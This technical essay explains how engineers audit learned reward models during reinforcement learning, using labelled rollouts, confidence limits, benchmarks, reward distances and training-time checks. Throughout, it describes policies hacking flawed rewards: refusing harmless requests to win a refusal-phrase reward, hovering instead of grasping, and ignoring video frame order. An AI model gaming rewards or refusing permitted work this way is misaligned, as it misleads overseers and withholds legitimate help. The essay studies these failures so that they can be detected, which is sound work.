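Someone then labels each rollout without seeing the reward model's score, because the score could influence their judgement in unclear cases. The labeller also needs information that the reward model lacks, such as a second camera view or a simulator's record. Otherwise both may make the same mistake. OpenAI's raters, for example, were misled by the robot hand in front of the camera.

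Next, the engineer sorts the failures by kind, such as dropped objects, wrong objects and attempts that stopped too early. The audit should report the true positive rate, the false positive rate overall and for each kind of failure, and an uncertainty interval for each rate. If the reward is a graded score, the engineer can compare the average score for each kind of failure with the average over all rollouts, as Luo and colleagues did for initial rollouts.

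The same labels can help set a confidence threshold, but the engineer should choose the threshold on half of the rollouts and measure the error rates on the other half. A threshold tuned on a few dozen examples will usually do worse on new ones.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the judge rejects all 40 failures in an audit. If its real false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.072. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore rules out only rates above about 7%. If the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the judge passes 90% of the successes and 7% of the failures, about 60% of the rewarded rollouts would still be failures.

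For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures:

| Failures labelled, none passed | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The limits are much wider for a single kind of failure. If only four of the 40 failures involve the wrong object and the judge rejects all four, that result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 53% for that kind. A kind that makes up 1% of failures is absent from two thirds of audits this size.

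Successes are even scarcer at the start of training. If 5% of rollouts succeed, an engineer needs about 800 rollouts to find 40 successes. If the judge passes 36 of those 40, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from 76% to 97%.

Using the judge's scores to choose which rollouts to label finds more false positives for the same number of labels. In the earlier example, the judge passed 140 of 1,000 rollouts and rejected the other 860. Labelling all 140 passes and 100 random rejections takes 240 labels and finds all 95 false positives, while a random sample of 240 rollouts would contain about 23. The true positive rate remains uncertain. Even if all 100 sampled rejections prove correct, about 25 of the 860 rejected rollouts could be successes, and the true positive rate could be as low as 64%.

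### Repeating the audit

An audit can't measure how the reward model treats failures the policy doesn't yet produce. Suppose one kind of failure occurs in 0.1% of attempts and scores higher than anything else. An audit of 40 attempts has a 4% chance of including it. Best-of-n sampling selects it whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens 1.6% of the time for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000.

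*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports an experiment on synthetic data that raised the scores of a few poor actions the initial policy rarely chose. As n, the number of samples from which the highest-scoring action is selected, grew, the average score of the selected actions kept rising. When the scoring error was large enough, their true value peaked and then fell. Reinforcement learning can similarly favour rare actions that the reward overrates, so the engineer needs to label new rollouts as the policy changes.

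The reward still needs to be checked even if the reward model is retrained. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots instead of eliminating them.

The highest-scoring rollouts deserve the most attention in a repeated audit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing the average proxy reward with the average true reward misses differences at the high end, which influence training more. It instead compares the whole distribution of scores with that of a gold reward model, which requires access to such a model.

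### What benchmarks measure

An engineer can score the same labelled rollouts with several reward models, and a public benchmark can help them choose which models to try. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 requests to language models, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. A reward model gets a point if it scores the correct answer highest, so guessing earns 25%. The requests cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

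A sixth group contains questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without scoring red much higher than green. About 70% of the requests came from unpublished conversations with real users, which reduces the risk that models had already been trained on them.

The best of the 2025 models averaged 84.1%, but its scores ranged from 66.3% on following precise instructions to 98.4% on staying on topic. An engineer training a policy to follow strict formats would learn little from the average.

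Malik and colleagues also list benchmarks for reward models that handle images. VL-RewardBench tests vision-language models as judges of answers about images, and MJ-Bench tests judges of generated pictures. Lee and colleagues' RoboRewardBench tests reward models on robot videos. All of these benchmarks use fixed collections of examples, so they can expose a generally weak reward model but not an error that only a particular policy will learn to exploit.

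### Do better scores lead to better policies?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well ranking accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained ten reward models on the same data, each with a different share of labels reversed. They then treated each model as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained a policy on the proxy and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward it achieved.

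The proxy's accuracy correlated with this result, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so a linear fit on accuracy would explain about 57% and 41% of the variation. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine how much true reward each extra point of proxy reward brings. Call this amount d. Then

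accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π.

An accuracy of 75% gives d = 0.5, and 90% gives d = 0.90. Some proxies did not follow this relationship. With one choice of true reward, the policies hardly overoptimised, while with another the true reward fell for nearly every proxy. Wen and colleagues suggest that errors other than simple noise caused these departures.

Malik and colleagues also found that RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N selection better than those of PPO training. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 answers. In PPO, however, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top-scoring models barely helped when they came from a different base model than the policy. They therefore recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own base model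 instead of simply using the top-ranked model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policies. For robots, Lee and colleagues measured their correlation of 0.83 across versions of a single reward model, so it is a weaker guide to choosing between different models.

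How well a test of a reward model predicts the results of training depends on the test's design. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that scores on a benchmark comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones correlated strongly with the optimised policies' results, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. Wen and colleagues also got somewhat better predictions from five answers per request than from two. For PPO, it helped to test whether the reward model could tell very good answers from average ones, since training soon moves beyond the poor ones.

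*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) recommends using the degree of overoptimisation to help design benchmarks, but not as the goal. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's weaknesses, predict training results better than averages do.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

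Comparing a learned reward directly with the true one avoids training a policy for every test. However, a simple difference between the two would be misleading, because some changes to a reward don't affect which policy is best. Examples include multiplying every reward by ten and adding the term γφ(s′) − φ(s), which Krack and colleagues used to speed up robot training.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores such changes. Rocamonde and colleagues later used it to evaluate CLIP.

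EPIC first converts each reward R for moving from state s to state s′ through action a into

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. This cancels the added term. If m is the average of φ, adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward changes the four parts of C by

- γφ(s′) − φ(s),
- γ²m − γφ(s′),
- φ(s) − γm,
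- γm − γ²m,

which sum to zero.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The correlation-based distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Multiplying a reward by ten does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale.

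Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance D between the learned and true rewards limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimising the learned one. The guarantee is weak in practice. If every true reward is +1 or −1, it is useful only when D is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above 0.97. D must be even smaller if the transitions used to compute it underrepresent those that the best policies make.

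The choice of transitions also matters in experiments. Gleave and colleagues used several rewards to train policies to move around a wall to a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two.

| Reward used in training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
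| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is a reward designed to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one distant state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely reached that state and the expert had no reason to go there, so Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than either of the good learned rewards did. The policy trained on Mirage did very badly. Only the mixture contained enough visits to that state to reveal the problem.

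Randomly combining states can also produce impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room, for which a learned reward may give meaningless values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, which avoids most such cases by using knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that contain only a small share of the possible transitions.

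Skalse, Farnik and other researchers proposed STARC, a family of distances that also accounts for the environment's dynamics. STARC standardises the size of the converted rewards before measuring the distance between them. For a given environment, a STARC distance gives upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss, while EPIC gives only an upper limit.

These distances compare one reward with another, so they can measure an error only if one of the two is correct. A correct reward can be available in a simulator, but a team that had one for a physical task would usually train on it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agrees, but reward models trained on similar data may agree because they share an error.

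### Measuring quality during training

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues measured how a policy's answers changed when it trained on flawed rewards. They used Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The policy received an image and a request, and had to help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. It trained on 649 requests, and a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, evaluated its answers to 320 others. Yao and colleagues call this evaluator the oracle.

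The simplest reward checked only whether an answer contained a refusal phrase. Refusing a harmful request scored +3 and answering it scored −3. For a harmless request, refusing scored −1.5 and answering scored +1.5. Although 64% of the training requests were harmless, a policy that always refused would average +0.12 and one that always answered would average −0.12, before small adjustments for length and repetition. Refusing has the higher expected score whenever a request has more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful. A second reward gave extra credit for words that also appeared in a reference answer.

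Yao and colleagues report several measures. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained policy's answers that the oracle classifies as hacking, for example because they refuse unnecessarily. The *reward–oracle gap* is the oracle's average score for the trained policy's answers minus its average for the initial policy's, on a scale from 0 to 10. Despite its name, it is not the difference between the reward and the oracle's score. A negative gap means quality fell during training.

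| Policy and reward | Reward hacking rate | Reward–oracle gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, refusal only | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 32 billion parameters, refusal only | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| 2 billion parameters, with reference answer | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 32 billion parameters, with reference answer | 11.9% | +0.22 |

The better reward reversed the average decline, but an average can hide individual answers that got worse. With the reference answer included, the oracle still scored 40% of the smallest model's answers and 26% of the largest model's lower than the initial policy's.

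The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the reward hacking rate among the requests for which training raised the proxy reward. In several settings it was higher than the overall rate, so gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created failures, but the measure alone can't show this, because it doesn't account for whether the initial answer was also a failure.

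Suppose 40 of 100 trained answers are hacking. The reward rose for 50 requests, and 25 of the trained answers to those requests are hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. If the initial answers to 20 of those 25 requests were already failures, only five failures are new. Labelling the initial answers too would show which failures are new.

### How often to check and when to stop

Reward hacking can appear within a few updates. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. Xu shuffled each video's frames and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer suggests that the model isn't using the order of events. The share of unchanged answers stayed between 75% and 78% until about step 16, then rose to about 91% by around step 24. A second training run gave almost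 the same curve.

Timing also affected how well the remedy worked. Xu added a penalty for correct answers that didn't change when the frames were shuffled. After 50 steps with the penalty, the share had fallen to 60% if it was introduced before the jump, but stayed between 78% and 88% if it was introduced well after. An engineer who first checked at step 50 would have missed the best time to act. Saving copies of the policy frequently makes it possible to return to an earlier one.

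The shuffling test needs no labels, so an engineer can run it often, but it is less useful for questions that don't depend on the order of events. Tracking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy was higher without the penalty (82%) than with it (61%). Xu tested only one model, so the timing of the jump may differ in others.

An engineer should choose a stopping rule before training, such as stopping if the labelled success rate falls or one kind of failure exceeds a set limit. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% at the 5% significance level, the engineer needs nearly 400 labels at each of the two checks being compared. Detecting a rise in one kind of failure from 5% to 25% takes only about 50 labels per check. Sorting failures by kind can therefore reveal reward hacking well before the overall success rate does.

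Automatic signals can help decide when to label more rollouts. In the mathematics experiments, sudden jumps in reward or KL divergence and sharp changes in answer length accompanied the collapses. Reward can also rise quickly while a model is hacking it. When Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase, the training algorithm RLOO raised the smallest model's reward fastest but had higher hacking rates than GRPO (67% to 68%, compared with 48% to 53%).

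Stopping training early works best when true success peaks and then declines. When success and failures rise together, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the engineer has to correct the reward instead.

### A second judge with the same errors

A second judge can grade far more rollouts than a person can, but its errors may overlap with the first judge's. Suppose two judges each pass 10% of failures, and a rollout earns a reward only if both pass it. The combined false positive rate is 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they make exactly the same errors.

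A second judge used only for monitoring can still miss reward hacking if it shares the first judge's errors. If both judges mistake a hovering gripper for success, for example, their scores rise together as the policy learns to hover, and the engineer has no disagreement to investigate. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

In a separate experiment with questions about charts, Yao and colleagues added to the reward a VLM's assessment of whether each answer was based on the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The same VLM served as the oracle, so part of the improvement may have come from the policy learning what that model accepts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the same concern about human approval. If it is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate the resulting policy, failures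 in training and evaluation will be correlated.

The engineer can measure this overlap with the labelled audit. Suppose each judge wrongly passes four out of the same 40 failures. If their errors were unrelated, both judges would pass three or more of the same failures in only about one audit in 630. Such an overlap would be strong evidence that the second judge is a poor check on the first. The calculation covers only failures in the audit, so the engineer should repeat it with new rollouts during training.

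### Does labelling defeat the purpose?

Developers use learned rewards to avoid labelling every attempt, and auditing the reward during a long training run brings back only a small part of that work. Each of Yao and colleagues' runs on the 649 requests generated eight answers per request and went through the set five times, which required 25,960 scores. An initial audit of 300 answers and five later audits of 100 each would require 800 labels, about 3% of the number of scores. In one of Luo and colleagues' drawer runs, the same plan would require labelling 16% of the 5,040 attempts.

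The initial labels are also reusable, because they describe the starting policy's rollouts. They can be used to test any number of reward models, and for every run that starts from that policy on the same tasks, but the later labels apply only to the run that produced the rollouts.

The objection is right for short runs on physical robots. Gumbsch and colleagues trained their robot to put a lid on a pot in about 100 episodes, fewer than the 300 attempts in the initial audit. A person could have graded every episode with less effort than the audit. Human grades also produced better policies than RoboReward's grades when Lee and colleagues compared the two.
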